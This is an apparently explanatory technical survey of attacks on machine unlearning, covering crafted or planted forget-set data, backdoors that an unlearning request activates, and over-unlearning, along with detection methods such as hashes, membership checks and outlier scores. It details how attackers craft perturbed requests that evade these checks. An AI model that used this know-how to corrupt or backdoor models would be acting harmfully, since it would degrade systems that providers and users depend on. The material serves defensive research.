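# Detecting malicious data in machine unlearning requests

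## How an unlearning request can harm a model

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if certain examples had never been part of its training. Demand for it comes largely from privacy law. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and the California Consumer Privacy Act let people ask for their personal data to be erased, but deleting a record from a database does not change a model already trained on it. *Threats, Attacks, and Defenses in Machine Unlearning* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2024) also lists copyright claims and outdated or incorrect records, for instance in healthcare, as reasons for unlearning.

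The forget set contains the examples that a request asks the model to unlearn, and the retain set contains the remaining training examples. Researchers usually judge unlearning by comparing the result with a model trained from scratch on the retain set alone. Training involves chance, so two runs on identical data give different weights. *Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2019) therefore requires that training on a point and then unlearning it produce the same distribution of models as never training on it. Looser definitions, such as the one in *Unlearning in- vs. out-of-distribution data in LLMs under gradient-based method* (2024), allow a bounded difference. Both definitions assume that the forget set is a subset of the training set. *Unlearn and Burn* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) points out that researchers have rarely asked what happens when it isn't.

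A malicious request is an unlearning request made to harm the model or the people who use it. A provider checks for malicious requests because it may not be able to trust the user. This differs from verifying that a provider really did the unlearning it claims to have done. Bourtoule and colleagues assume an honest provider who has to convince a user, but a separate literature drops that assumption. *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning* (Zhou, Zhu and Liu, 2026) shows that a provider can fake the expected outputs while leaving the model's internal representations unchanged.

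### Exact and approximate unlearning

Exact unlearning retrains all or part of the model without the forget set. Bourtoule and colleagues designed a well-known scheme for this called SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced, aggregated). The provider splits the training data into, say, 20 shards, trains a separate model on each, and combines the models' predictions by vote. Each example sits in only one shard, so deleting it means retraining only one model. Slicing saves more time. The provider feeds each shard to its model one slice at a time and saves the weights before adding each new slice, so retraining can resume from the last saved weights that precede the deleted example.

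With $S$ shards and $R$ slices per shard, the best-case speed-up for a single request is $(R+1)S/2$, or 510-fold for 20 shards and 50 slices. Bourtoule and colleagues measured far smaller speed-ups for several requests at a time: 4.63-fold for 8 requests on Purchase, a dataset of shopping records, and 2.45-fold for 18 requests on SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers. Accuracy fell by less than 2 percentage points in both cases. On ImageNet, a much harder photograph dataset, the speed-up was 1.36-fold and the method lowered top-5 accuracy by 19.45 points. Transfer learning (starting from a model already trained on other data) cut that loss to about 2 points.

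Approximate unlearning adjusts the existing weights to imitate retraining at lower cost. The simplest method is gradient ascent. Ordinary training computes a loss $\ell$, which measures how wrong the model is on an example, and moves the weights $\theta$ a small step in the direction that lowers it. Gradient ascent takes the step in the opposite direction, on the forget set $F$:

$$\theta' = \theta + \eta \cdot \frac{1}{|F|}\sum_{(x,y)\in F}\nabla_\theta\,\ell(x,y;\theta)$$

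Here $\eta$ is the step size and $\nabla_\theta\,\ell$ is the gradient, which lists how fast the loss changes with each weight. According to *Negative Preference Optimization* (2024), the rationale is that raising the loss on the forget set roughly reverts the training that lowered it. In their experiments, Huang and colleagues used a single such step when the forget set had fewer than 128 images.

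Everything inside the sum comes from the submitted examples. If the provider computes it from the files that the user uploads, with no look at the original records, then the user has chosen the direction in which the weights move. The effect on some other example $r$, one that nobody asked to delete, follows from a first-order approximation:

$$\ell(r;\theta')-\ell(r;\theta)\;\approx\;\eta\,\bar g_F\cdot g_r$$

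where $\bar g_F$ is the average gradient of the submitted examples and $g_r$ is the gradient of $r$. The loss on $r$ goes up when the two point the same way.

It helps to treat gradients as coordinates. Take a toy model with two weights, so that every example is a point on a plane. An honest photograph sits at (0.2, 0.1), a crafted one at (−1.5, 2.0), and a photograph in the retain set at (−0.4, 0.5). With $\eta = 0.1$, unlearning the honest photograph changes the loss on the retained one by 0.1 × (0.2 × −0.4 + 0.1 × 0.5) = −0.003, which is next to nothing. Unlearning the crafted photograph changes it by 0.1 × (−1.5 × −0.4 + 2.0 × 0.5) = +0.16. A real network has millions of weights and its gradient space has as many dimensions, but the arithmetic is the same. (Some variants of gradient ascent add a term that holds performance on the retain set steady. Huang and colleagues tested their attack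 on two of those as well.)

Under SISA, a request only identifies the record to delete. The provider looks up the record, deletes its own copy and retrains, so the pixel values the user sent never enter the computation. This would prevent a whole class of attacks if every provider could use it, but many can't afford to keep the training data and retrain. *From Anchors to Supervision* (2026) proposes another way to keep user-supplied content out of the update, this time for language models. The user only names the person or thing to forget, and the provider works out the forget set.

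### Three kinds of malicious request

Altered data are submitted examples that differ from anything in the training set, often by a perturbation too small to see. An attacker can use them to target the update formula directly, without first planting data in the training set.

Planted data are examples that the attacker adds to the training set in order to request their removal later. In the typical version, which Liu and colleagues describe, the attacker contributes poisoned examples that would corrupt the model and mitigation examples that cancel the poison, so the trained model appears normal. The attacker then asks the provider to delete the mitigation examples. If the provider complies, it ends up with a model trained on clean data plus poison. Retraining from scratch offers no protection, since it would produce exactly that model.

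An attacker can request the deletion of genuine training examples chosen because removing them does unusual harm. Bourtoule and colleagues noted that accuracy can fall, even under full retraining, if the deleted points are prototypical or too numerous. Zhao and colleagues later treated the selection as an optimisation problem. According to *How Secure is Forgetting?* (Shafi K.P., Nicolazzo and colleagues, 2025), each candidate deletion is an on-off variable, which makes the problem intractable to solve directly, so Zhao's team replaced these variables with smooth functions that an optimiser can handle. The attacker can submit the resulting deletions in one batch or spread them over time to attract less notice.

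Liu and colleagues divide attacks into direct ones, which happen wholly at the unlearning stage, and preconditioned ones, which need preparation during training. A three-way split is more useful for detection, because a check could find different things in each case. Altered data fail a comparison with the training set, if the provider can make one. Planted data pass it but may still behave oddly. When the attacker chooses genuine data, there may be nothing wrong with any single example.

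Some attacks combine data poisoning during training with a later unlearning request. *When Forgetting Triggers Backdoors* (2025) describes one that injects malicious noise during training and then requests the deletion of unaltered samples only, so a filter on the forget set receives only legitimate data. *How to Protect Models against Adversarial Unlearning?* (2025) notes that in a large system, malicious requests mix with honest ones, which could worsen the damage or happen to stabilise the model and thwart the attack.

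### What attackers want and what they know

The least targeted attacks aim to lower a model's accuracy overall. Huang and colleagues did this with altered images on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour pictures in ten classes. Using forget sets of 10 to 100 images, they reduced test accuracy to as low as 3.6%, where random guessing would give 10%. On ImageNet, accuracy fell as low as 0.4%. These are the worst results from a search over attack settings, so they are better evidence of how much damage is possible than of what a typical attack does.

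A subtler attack makes the model commit one particular mistake, such as misidentifying a certain face, while everything else works. An attacker may similarly want a backdoor, which leaves the model behaving normally until an input contains a trigger, such as a small patch in the corner of an image. The model then gives the answer the attacker chose. *Protecting Sensitive Knowledge Under LLM Unlearning* (2026) surveys several attacks that plant a backdoor during training and leave it dormant until an unlearning request activates it.

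An unlearning request can do harm without reducing the model's accuracy. Liu and colleagues describe a slow-down attack on systems that handle most deletions with an approximate update, which takes little computation, and retrain fully when the accumulated error gets too large. The attacker poisons the training data so that full retraining happens sooner, and the provider pays for the computing. SISA has a similar weakness. Sharding stops saving time once the requests exceed about three times the number of shards, so an attacker could slow the system just by sending enough requests. *Towards Unveiling Predictive Uncertainty Vulnerabilities* (2025) describes an attack that distorts the model's confidence without changing its predicted labels, so an accuracy test would not detect it.

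An attacker's knowledge determines how much of this they can carry out. In Huang and colleagues' white-box attack, the attacker has the model's weights, simulates the provider's unlearning step, and measures the resulting loss on the retain set. The attacker then back-propagates through the whole simulation to find which pixel changes would increase that loss. The attack also assumes knowledge of the unlearning method and access to some training data, though Huang and colleagues report that it can remain very effective when either is missing.

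A black-box attacker can only send queries, so Huang and colleagues replace the exact gradient with an estimate. They add a little random noise to the submitted images, separately subtract the same noise from them, and compare the two resulting losses. CIFAR-10 accuracy still fell to 8.5%, and ImageNet accuracy to 1.3%. However, the attack uses the loss after unlearning, so each query requires someone to run a trial unlearning and report the result. A public service that returns class probabilities reveals much less.

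An attacker without access to the model can still prepare a request on a different model and hope that it also harms the target. Huang and colleagues found that this sometimes works. An adaptive attacker knows which detector is in use and designs the request to pass it. Tests that include only attackers who don't know about the detector are therefore easier for it to pass.

### A worked example: over-unlearning

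*A Duty to Forget, a Right to be Assured?* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) studies an attacker with limited capabilities who targets a cloud service. A developer trains a model and hands it to a server, which keeps a test set but no copy of the training data. Users who contributed data can upload it again to have the model unlearn it. The attacker is one of these users and, like any other customer, can query the model and see the class probabilities.

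Honest deletion also lowers accuracy somewhat, so measuring the attack's harm requires a baseline. Hu and colleagues run the same unlearning method twice, once on the user's original images and once on a doctored version of them. If the second model is less accurate on the class those images belong to, they call the result over-unlearning. In their illustration, a model recognises dogs with 90% accuracy, and unlearning a tenth of the original dog pictures lowers that to 88%. If unlearning doctored copies of the same pictures lowers it to 80%, the request has removed more than it should.

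The main experiments use an unlearning method by Warnecke and colleagues. It combines gradient ascent on the submitted images with gradient descent on images of random noise, which in effect overwrite the submitted ones. The method needs only the submitted images, so it suits a server that has no training data, but this also exposes the server to malicious requests.

The first way of doctoring the images is blending. The attacker mixes each airplane picture with a picture of a cat, hoping that the model will unlearn cats too. Mixing the pictures requires no access to the model, but the attacker does query it to label each blend with the model's own prediction. Blending barely works. With half-and-half blends, unlearning 400 pictures lowered accuracy on cats by 1.4 points, and unlearning 2,000 lowered it by 8.1 points. On two other datasets, CIFAR-100 and STL-10, Hu and colleagues saw no effect.

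The second way, pushing, works much better. The attacker moves each picture towards the model's decision boundary, where its answer changes from one class to another. The attacker can't see the model's weights, so they estimate which direction to move by changing the pixels slightly and observing how the probabilities change. Pushing-I submits the last version that the model still labels correctly, and Pushing-II submits the first version that it gets wrong. The pictures look untouched, with an average structural similarity to the originals of about 0.97 (1 means identical).

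Hu and colleagues say the effect occurs because examples near the boundary carry more information. The update formula suggests a more mechanical reason. For the standard classification loss, the gradient's size scales with how far the probability of the submitted label falls short of 1. A picture that the model labels with 99% confidence has a shortfall of 0.01. Moving it to the boundary, where the probability is near 0.5, makes the shortfall about fifty times larger, so the picture changes the weights far more.

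The attacker can also choose which boundary to approach. In one experiment, Hu and colleagues pushed airplane pictures towards "cat". The original model, a VGG network (a common design for image recognition), correctly classified 878 of the 1,000 airplane pictures in the CIFAR-10 test set. The table tracks those 878 pictures.

| Model | Still "airplane", 400 images submitted | Now "cat", 400 images submitted | Still "airplane", 2,000 images submitted | Now "cat", 2,000 images submitted |
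|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 878 | 0 | 878 | 0 |
| Normal unlearning | 817 | 2 | 708 | 5 |
| Pushing-I | 509 | 25 | 26 | 378 |
| Pushing-II | 538 | 20 | 31 | 247 |

The 26 correct answers left after the attack should be compared with 708, not 878, because an honest user deleting the same 2,000 pictures would also have reduced the model's correct answers by 170. Such attacks are commonly measured by their attack success rate, the share of attempts that produce the result the attacker wanted. For backdoors, Shafi K.P. and colleagues define it as the share of doctored inputs that the model assigns to the attacker's chosen class. The rate is meaningful only when the attacker's aim is specified. Over the 878 pictures here, Pushing-I succeeded 43% of the time if the aim was to have airplanes classified as cats, and 97% of the time if the aim was to stop the model from recognizing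 airplanes.

The damage also spread to other classes. When Hu and colleagues pushed 2,000 airplane pictures without picking a target class, accuracy over all ten classes was 66.4%, against 78.7% after normal unlearning. A single class can account for at most 10 points of that 12.3-point difference, so at least 2.3 points came from other classes. On CIFAR-100, the overall loss was only 0.6 points, but the attacked class suffered much more. With 200 submitted pictures of apples pushed towards "sweet pepper", correct answers for apples fell from 71 to 2, compared with 54 after normal unlearning. A provider who watches only overall accuracy would probably miss this damage.

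The headline figure may overstate the danger. The 2,000 pictures were half of the airplanes in the training data, and few real users own half of a class. The model was also weak, with 79.8% test accuracy before the request. On a ResNet, another common design, 400 pushed pictures lowered overall accuracy by at most 2.5 points, compared with 5.7 on the VGG network. But the attack needed neither the model's weights nor the training data, and the smaller request for 400 pictures still reduced the number of correctly classified airplanes to about 290 when Hu and colleagues left the direction free.

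### Scoring a detector

A detector scores each request, or each example in it, for how suspicious it looks. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that the detector scores a random malicious example above a random honest one. Suppose three malicious requests score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and four honest ones score 0.8, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1. The malicious request scores higher in 9 of the 12 possible pairs of one malicious and one honest request, so the AUROC is 0.75. Random guessing would get 0.5, and a perfect detector would get 1.

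An operator still has to pick a threshold. Flagging every request that scores above 0.6 catches two of the three malicious requests, but it also flags one of the four honest ones, which is a false alarm. Lowering the threshold to 0.35 catches all three malicious requests but adds a second false alarm.

False alarms are a bigger problem than a detector's AUROC indicates, because most requests are presumably honest. If a detector catches 90% of malicious requests and has a false-alarm rate of 5%, then out of 10 malicious requests and 10,000 honest ones, it flags 9 malicious requests and 500 honest ones. Fewer than 2 in 100 flagged requests are malicious. The people who made the 500 honest requests may have a legal right to deletion, and Hu and colleagues warn that wrongly rejecting such requests could expose a provider to fines under the GDPR.

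## Checking whether the data was in the training set

A membership check tests whether a submitted example was in the training set. Liu and colleagues list such checks among the defences against malicious requests. The checks are most obviously useful for catching altered data, because many unlearning services work from data that users upload. In *SMS* (2025), for example, the user uploads the data to erase, and the server then unlearns it.

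To check an upload, a provider needs something to compare it with. The less the provider keeps, the cruder the comparison.

### Exact hashes

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length, called a hash, which is 32 bytes long for SHA-256. The same file always gives the same hash, and nobody knows how to find two different files that share one. A provider can hash every training image, delete the images and keep the hashes. For the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10, the hashes take up 1.6 megabytes, compared with about 150 for the raw pixels. When a request arrives, the provider hashes the submitted image and searches the list for an exact match, so there is no threshold to tune.

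The provider can catch any altered image by comparing its hash with the hashes of the training images. If the attacker changes even one pixel by one shade, the hash no longer matches and the provider rejects the image.

The same thing happens to many honest users, because the hash depends on the file's exact bytes, not on what the picture shows. Suppose someone contributed a PNG file, and the copy they still have is a JPEG that a messaging app made from it. JPEG saves space by discarding fine detail, so the pixel values differ slightly and the hashes differ entirely. The test treats the copy as a different picture. Hu and colleagues list compression, transmission faults and transcoding among the things that can cause such mismatches. The provider could hash the decoded pixels instead of the file. That would match copies converted to another format without loss, but not copies converted to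 JPEG, which can lose data even at the highest quality setting.

Hu and colleagues also object on privacy grounds. In the service they study, the developer keeps the training data away from the server, and giving the server hashes partly undoes that separation. Anyone with the list of hashes can hash a photograph and find out whether it was in the training set. If the model was trained on patients with a particular disease, a match reveals a diagnosis. A hash that depends on a secret key would limit this check to whoever holds the key.

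### Perceptual hashes and embeddings

A perceptual hash is designed to change little when the picture changes little. The simplest kind, the average hash, shrinks the picture to an 8 by 8 grid of grey squares and computes their mean brightness. It then records a 1 for each square brighter than the mean and a 0 for each of the others. To compare two pictures, the provider counts how many of the 64 bits differ. Compressing a picture might flip a few bits, while two unrelated pictures will differ in around half.

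The provider now needs a threshold, $\tau$, and rejects a request if the nearest stored hash is more than $\tau$ away. Raising $\tau$ admits more legitimate copies, but it also lets an attacker submit data that differs more from the training data.

The other common designs differ in what the bits record. A difference hash records whether each square is brighter than its neighbour. Another type, called the perceptual hash like the family as a whole, splits the picture into coarse and fine patterns with a cosine transform and keeps only the coarse ones. A wavelet hash does something similar with a wavelet transform.

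All of these leave a gap between what the provider checks and what it unlearns. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 colour values. The hash summarises them in about 64 bits, but the unlearning update uses all of them. An attacker can therefore change the picture in many ways that alter the update but not the hash.

An embedding is a longer summary, a list of numbers that a neural network computes from the picture. LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity) runs two pictures through an image-recognition network and measures the distance between the network's internal activations, using weights fitted to human judgements of similarity. The provider again rejects any picture farther than $\tau$ from every stored example. Embeddings don't necessarily save storage. In the version of LPIPS built on a VGG network, the first set of activations for a CIFAR-sized picture has 65,536 numbers, far more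 than the picture has.

### Stored images and membership inference

A provider that keeps the training images can compare pixels directly. The usual measure is the $\ell_2$ distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel differences between two images. Again, a request fails if the distance from its image to the nearest stored image exceeds $\tau$.

Measuring a picture's distance to the original uses all the information in the picture, but it can't distinguish a harmful change from a harmless one. If compression shifts each of the 3,072 values in an honest user's picture by 0.02, on a scale from 0 to 1, the distance to the original is $0.02 \times \sqrt{3072} \approx 1.1$. If an attacker keeps the total change below 0.5, the attacker's picture will be closer to the original than the honest user's.

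Membership inference requires no stored data, because the provider queries the model instead. Models tend to have a lower loss on examples they were trained on, so the simplest version accepts an example if its loss is below a threshold. Liu and colleagues describe a more elaborate version, in which the provider trains several "shadow" models that imitate the target model. The provider knows which examples each shadow model was trained on, and can use the shadow models' outputs to train a classifier that separates examples that were in the training set from those that were not.

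Hu and colleagues wrote in 2023 that checking requests this way needs a lot of computation, has low accuracy, and works poorly on models that generalise well. Figures from Huang and colleagues illustrate the last point. After an honest request to unlearn 100 images, their CIFAR-10 model correctly classified 99.4% of the retained images and 88.3% of the test images. A provider that treated every correctly classified image as a training image would accept almost nine in ten of the images the model had never seen. A threshold on the loss is a finer test, but the losses of training images and unseen images also overlap.

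A low loss is also weak evidence that the upload is the original training image, because a model that fits an image closely will usually fit a slightly altered copy too. A strict loss threshold could still help, because an example on which the model is already confident tends to have a small gradient, so unlearning it moves the weights less. But the model fits some genuine training examples poorly, and a strict threshold would reject their owners' requests.

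### Differentiating through the unlearning step

The most direct test of these checks is in Huang and colleagues' *Unlearn and Burn*, which appeared at ICLR 2025, a machine learning conference. Their attack finds pixel changes by differentiating through the provider's update. Let $\theta'$ be the weights after one step of gradient ascent on the forget set $F$, and let $L_R(\theta')$ be the loss on the retain set afterwards. The attacker wants to know how this loss responds to each pixel of a submitted image $x$ with label $y$. By the chain rule,

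$$\nabla_x L_R(\theta') = \frac{\eta}{|F|}\,\nabla_x\big(v\cdot\nabla_\theta\,\ell(x,y;\theta)\big), \qquad v=\nabla_\theta L_R(\theta')$$

where $v$ is held fixed while differentiating. It is the direction in weight space that increases the retain loss fastest. The dot product measures how strongly the image's own gradient points that way, and the outer derivative gives the pixel changes that would make it point that way more.

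Computing this involves differentiating a gradient, which standard software can do without writing out the full matrix of second derivatives. The attacker starts with real training images and repeatedly makes small changes to the pixels, recomputing after each change and leaving the labels as they are. A thousand rounds took about 72 seconds of GPU time for CIFAR-10 and between 13 and 29 minutes for ImageNet.

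For the worst of five randomly selected forget sets, this white-box attack lowered test accuracy to 3.6% on CIFAR-10 and 0.4% on ImageNet. The table gives the mean drop in test accuracy across the five sets, in percentage points, with the best attack settings for each.

| Images in the request | CIFAR-10, white-box | CIFAR-10, black-box | ImageNet, white-box | ImageNet, black-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
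| 10 | 80.2 | 35.6 | 34.6 | 62.4 |
| 20 | 82.3 | 24.7 | 69.3 | 53.8 |
| 50 | 80.8 | 14.2 | 86.2 | 50.4 |
| 100 | 81.5 | 10.1 | 88.3 | 23.7 |

On CIFAR-10, the average white-box result is almost as bad as the worst case. The black-box results call for more caution because the abstract reports 8.5% remaining accuracy on CIFAR-10, while the largest drop in test accuracy in the detailed results is 38 points, which would leave about half of the test images correctly classified. The detailed figure seems safer to use. The ten-image results on ImageNet are also noisy. The white-box attack does worse than the black-box attack there, even though access to the weights shouldn't make an attacker less effective, and the white-box standard deviation is 35 points.

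Small requests are more dangerous than large ones when the attacker has to prepare them on a substitute model. Huang and colleagues trained such a model, prepared some requests on it, and submitted them to the real target. Requests of ten images lowered the target's accuracy on the retain set by an average of 48 points, while requests of a hundred lowered it by fewer than 4. Limiting the size of requests would therefore do little against this attacker. Preparing a request for the wrong unlearning method also made little difference. The maximum drops were 91 to 94 points for 20 images, though all three methods in that test were forms of gradient ascent.

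The attack can also target a single class. Huang and colleagues greatly reduced accuracy on whichever CIFAR-10 class they targeted, while keeping the drop in the other classes below 10%.

The attacker can start from random pixels instead of real training images. Black-box requests made this way lowered accuracy on the retain set by up to 67 points. Huang and colleagues expect that a membership check would catch these requests. Even a weak check helps here, because it forces the attacker to obtain something close to a training image.

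### Six checks against compressed copies

Huang and colleagues tested six checks: the four perceptual hashes described above, LPIPS, and pixel distance. They ran the attack on 100 CIFAR images, with and without a limit on how far the altered images could move from the originals. They enforced the limit by pulling the images back within a fixed $\ell_2$ distance after every step.

A detector also needs honest requests for comparison, and Huang and colleagues used JPEG copies of the same images, saved at various quality settings. To succeed, a check must measure a greater distance from the originals to the attacker's versions than to the JPEG copies.

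Without the limit, the checks did fairly well, with an AUROC above 0.7 in most cases. LPIPS was highly effective and among the strongest. With the limit, the attack did slightly less damage, but the AUROC often dropped well below 0.5, and LPIPS became the weakest check.

An AUROC below 0.5 means that the malicious images usually look more genuine than the honest ones. Suppose three honest copies are at distances 3, 4 and 5 from their originals, and three malicious images are at 1, 2 and 4.5. The malicious image has the larger distance in only two of the nine malicious-honest pairs (4.5 against 3 and 4.5 against 4), so the AUROC is 2/9, or about 0.22. To accept all three honest users, the provider has to set $\tau$ to at least 5, which also lets all three malicious images pass. If it sets $\tau$ to 2.5, it rejects every honest user and stops only one of the malicious images.

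In principle, the provider could reverse the rule and flag images that are suspiciously close to an original, which would turn 0.22 into 0.78. But an attacker who knew about the reversed rule could add harmless noise to move the image farther from the original. The provider would also have to exempt exact matches, or it would flag every user who submitted an unaltered original.

Huang and colleagues don't explain why LPIPS did so badly. One plausible reason is that it was fitted to human judgements. People notice the blocks and smears left by heavy compression more than the attacker's changes, which are small and spread over the picture. LPIPS would then score the honest user's compressed copy as more distorted than the attacker's.

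How much this matters in practice depends on what honest users send. If most of them still have the original file, an exact hash would work for them and only the rest would need a looser check. The test also used pictures 32 pixels square, and compression may affect full-size photographs differently. However, the results may understate the problem, because the attacker in this experiment limited the pixel distance but did not try to fool any particular hash or LPIPS. An adaptive attacker could do so by adding the check's own distance to the quantity they minimise.

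### A linear model where tiny changes suffice

In an appendix, Huang and colleagues prove that an attack of this kind exists for a very simple model. Each of the $n$ training examples has a label $y$ of +1 or −1 and an input $x$, a random vector of length about 1 in a space with far more than $n$ dimensions. Training adds up the products $y_i x_i$ to get $\hat h=\sum_i y_i x_i$, and the model predicts the sign of $\hat h\cdot x$. To unlearn an example, the provider subtracts its $yx$. If the examples to be unlearned are genuine training examples, this gives exactly the same model as retraining on the retain set.

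The attacker shifts each of $m$ submitted examples by a small distance $\varepsilon$ along the model's own direction, sending $x+\varepsilon y\,\hat h/\lVert\hat h\rVert$ in place of $x$. All the shifts add up, and the provider ends up with

$$\tilde h=\hat h_{\text{retain}}-\frac{\varepsilon m}{\lVert\hat h\rVert}\,\hat h$$

where $\hat h_{\text{retain}}$ is the correct answer. Take any retained example and compute $y\,(\tilde h\cdot x)$, which is positive if the model classifies it correctly. Random vectors in so many dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so the example's dot product with the rest of the sum is close to zero, and $\lVert\hat h\rVert$ is about $\sqrt n$. That leaves roughly $1-\varepsilon m/\sqrt n$. Once $m$ exceeds $\sqrt n/\varepsilon$, this is negative for every retained example, and the model gets all of them wrong.

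With 10,000 training examples and shifts a tenth as long as the examples, the attacker needs a little over 1,000 submissions. With 1,200 submissions, the score is $1 - 0.1 \times 1200/100 = -0.2$. The attacker needs to know the model but doesn't need to know anything about the retain set.

In this setting, if the provider halves its distance threshold, the attacker has to submit twice as many examples. The attack becomes impossible only when that number exceeds the size of the training set. This result does not apply directly to neural networks. The proof requires more than a billion dimensions for 10,000 examples, and a model with so many dimensions for so few examples can't perform well on new data. The proof also requires a large request, while ten images were enough in the experiments. Huang and colleagues suspect that neural networks are instead vulnerable because small changes in the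 pixels can cause much larger changes in the gradient.

### Unlearning the stored original

Huang and colleagues propose that the provider use the submitted image only to search its stored training images, then unlearn the closest match. In the two-weight example from the previous section, suppose that the crafted photograph at (−1.5, 2.0) was an altered copy of the honest one at (0.2, 0.1). The search returns the honest one, so the loss on the retained photograph changes by −0.003 instead of +0.16. This method also handles the compressed copy, because its closest match is still the right original.

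However, a similarity search always returns a match, even for a picture that was never in the training set. In that case the match will be somebody else's picture, and the provider will delete the wrong person's data. The provider therefore still needs to set a maximum distance or, better, keep a record of who contributed what, so that it can search only the requester's contributions. A generous maximum distance is safer here than in the earlier checks, because the attacker no longer chooses the pixels used for the update. At worst, a mistaken match makes the model unlearn one genuine example that it should have kept.

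A provider can also skip the search and accept only a reference to a stored record. *zkUnlearner* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes such a system. It assumes that data owners may submit modified data or request unlearning to degrade the model, and that the company training the model may secretly keep data it has promised to remove. A cryptographic commitment fixes each dataset in advance, hiding its contents and preventing anyone from changing them later. To request unlearning, an owner privately sends the positions of the examples to be removed from her committed dataset. The company retrains without them and publishes a zero-knowledge proof that it used the correct data. The proof does not reveal the data or the model.

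The same system lets owners remove parts of an example, such as the pixels that show a face, while the rest stays in training. This is useful for privacy, but it restores some of the ability to alter data that the index had removed, because a requester can change a training image by blanking out chosen pixels. A provider that wants full protection from altered data would have to restrict requests to whole examples or check the masks separately.

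Wang and colleagues are unusual in focusing on the requester. *Towards Reliable Forgetting* (2025) surveys verification methods in which an auditor tests the provider's work. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) likewise covers proofs that a provider trained a model properly, unlearned an example, and no longer has that example in its dataset. None of these proofs shows that the requester had a legitimate reason to ask.

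Other designs keep the upload out of the update as a side effect. In *Efficient Unlearning with Privacy Guarantees* (2025), the provider first trains a model on a randomised, privacy-protected version of the data, then trains it further on the originals. When a request arrives, the provider rolls back to the protected model and trains it on the retained originals. It never uses the raw forget set after the rollback, so altered pixels in the upload cannot affect the update.

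### What it costs to keep the data

All of these remedies require the provider to store training data, which many providers want to avoid. Newatia, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* that the risks of storage, such as database breaches, grow over time. A privacy service would be exposing everyone's photographs to these risks for years in order to delete a few safely. Hu and colleagues' server holds no training data, partly for this reason, and could not adopt these remedies without changing its whole arrangement with the developer.

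But discarding the training data also limits unlearning. *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization* (2026) proves that methods given only the trained model and the forget set can't, in general, combine a strong unlearning guarantee with useful accuracy.

The proof relies on the fact that different datasets can produce the same model but require different answers after the same deletion. Suppose the model is just the median of its dataset. The datasets {1, 5, 6} and {4, 5, 9} both have median 5, but after deleting the 5, retraining gives 3.5 for the first and 6.5 for the second. A method that receives only "the model is 5, delete 5" has to give the same answer for both, so it is wrong for at least one. The missing information has to be stored somewhere. A provider that relies on uploads because it has thrown away its data is therefore exposed to altered data and may be unable to unlearn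 properly even for honest users.

### What passes every membership check

Data that an attacker planted in the training set will pass this check. Looking up the original training record doesn't help either, because that record is what the attacker wants deleted. *From Anchors to Supervision* warns that auditing the forget set alone may not be enough to rule out stealthy attacks.

Genuine training examples also pass this check, and Huang and colleagues confirmed that an attacker can still do damage by choosing which ones to delete. *Modeling Deletion Requests in Machine Unlearning* (2026) gives reasons to doubt that a provider could recognise such requests by checking whether they are a random sample of the data or whether many arrive together. Honest requests are unlikely to be random, as people may query the model first and ask for deletion only if it reproduces their information. They can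 also be coordinated, for instance when the members of a guild vote to have all their work removed at once.

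## Outlier tests and the shape of data they assume

A provider can still run an outlier test on a request that passes a membership check. The test flags examples that lie far from the rest of their class by some measure, regardless of where they came from.

These tests come from work on data poisoning, in which an attacker adds harmful examples to a training set and the defender tries to remove them before training. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, call this filtering data sanitisation. Mistakes are more serious in unlearning, because a provider who flags a twentieth of deletion requests has to answer to the people who sent them, whereas a defender who discards a twentieth of the training data loses little. The experiments below all concern training data rather than deletion requests, so their detection rates apply to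 unlearning only by analogy.

### Five scores

Every test starts by turning an example into a list of numbers $z$. These can be its pixels, its learned features (the activations in one of the network's later layers) or the gradient of its loss. The simplest score is the distance to the class mean $\mu$:

$$s(z)=\lVert z-\mu\rVert$$

Koh and colleagues applied this distance test to pixels, learned features, and word counts from emails and film reviews. They also tested a variant called the slab, which measures distance only along the line between two class means.

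A class usually spreads more in some directions than in others. Mahalanobis distance allows for this by using the covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which records how much the class varies in each direction:

$$s(z)=\sqrt{(z-\mu)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu)}$$

Suppose a class has a standard deviation of 10 horizontally and 1 vertically. A point 10 units to the right of the mean scores 1, and a point 5 units above it scores 5, so the second is more suspicious although it is closer. Ordinary distance gives the same scores if the data is first whitened, meaning rescaled so that the class varies equally in every direction. This works for learned features and small images. For the gradients of a network with a million weights, $\Sigma$ would have a trillion entries and couldn't be inverted without more than a million examples per class.

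The nearest-neighbour score is the distance from an example to its $k$-th nearest neighbour. Koh and colleagues used $k=5$. The score doesn't use the mean, so it suits classes made up of several groups. A provider can compute it on pixels, features or gradients.

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, look for a direction that many malicious examples share. They train a network on the suspect data, collect the features $R(x_i)$ of every example in a class, and subtract the class average $\hat R$. They then find the direction $v$ in which the results vary most, which is the top singular vector of the centred features, and score each example by

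$$\tau_i=\big((R(x_i)-\hat R)\cdot v\big)^2$$

If the defender expects at most $\varepsilon$ poisoned examples in the class, they remove the $1.5\varepsilon$ examples with the highest scores and retrain. On CIFAR-10, 250 poisoned images (5% of a class) were enough to install a backdoor that worked on about 90% of test images with the trigger. After removal and retraining, the backdoor's success rate was within 1% of a clean network's rate. The method worked on learned features but failed on raw pixels, where the backdoor's signal was too weak.

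An attacker can hide from the spectral score by spreading the examples over several directions, because the score only uses one. Dong, Hopkins and Li (2019), in *Quantum Entropy Scoring for Fast Robust Mean Estimation and Improved Outlier Detection*, give every direction some weight, and more to those with a high variance. Their quantum entropy (QUE) score borrows its mathematics from physics but runs on an ordinary computer:

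$$\tau=(z-\mu)^\top U(z-\mu),\qquad U=\frac{\exp(\alpha\Sigma/\lVert\Sigma\rVert)}{\operatorname{tr}\,\exp(\alpha\Sigma/\lVert\Sigma\rVert)}$$

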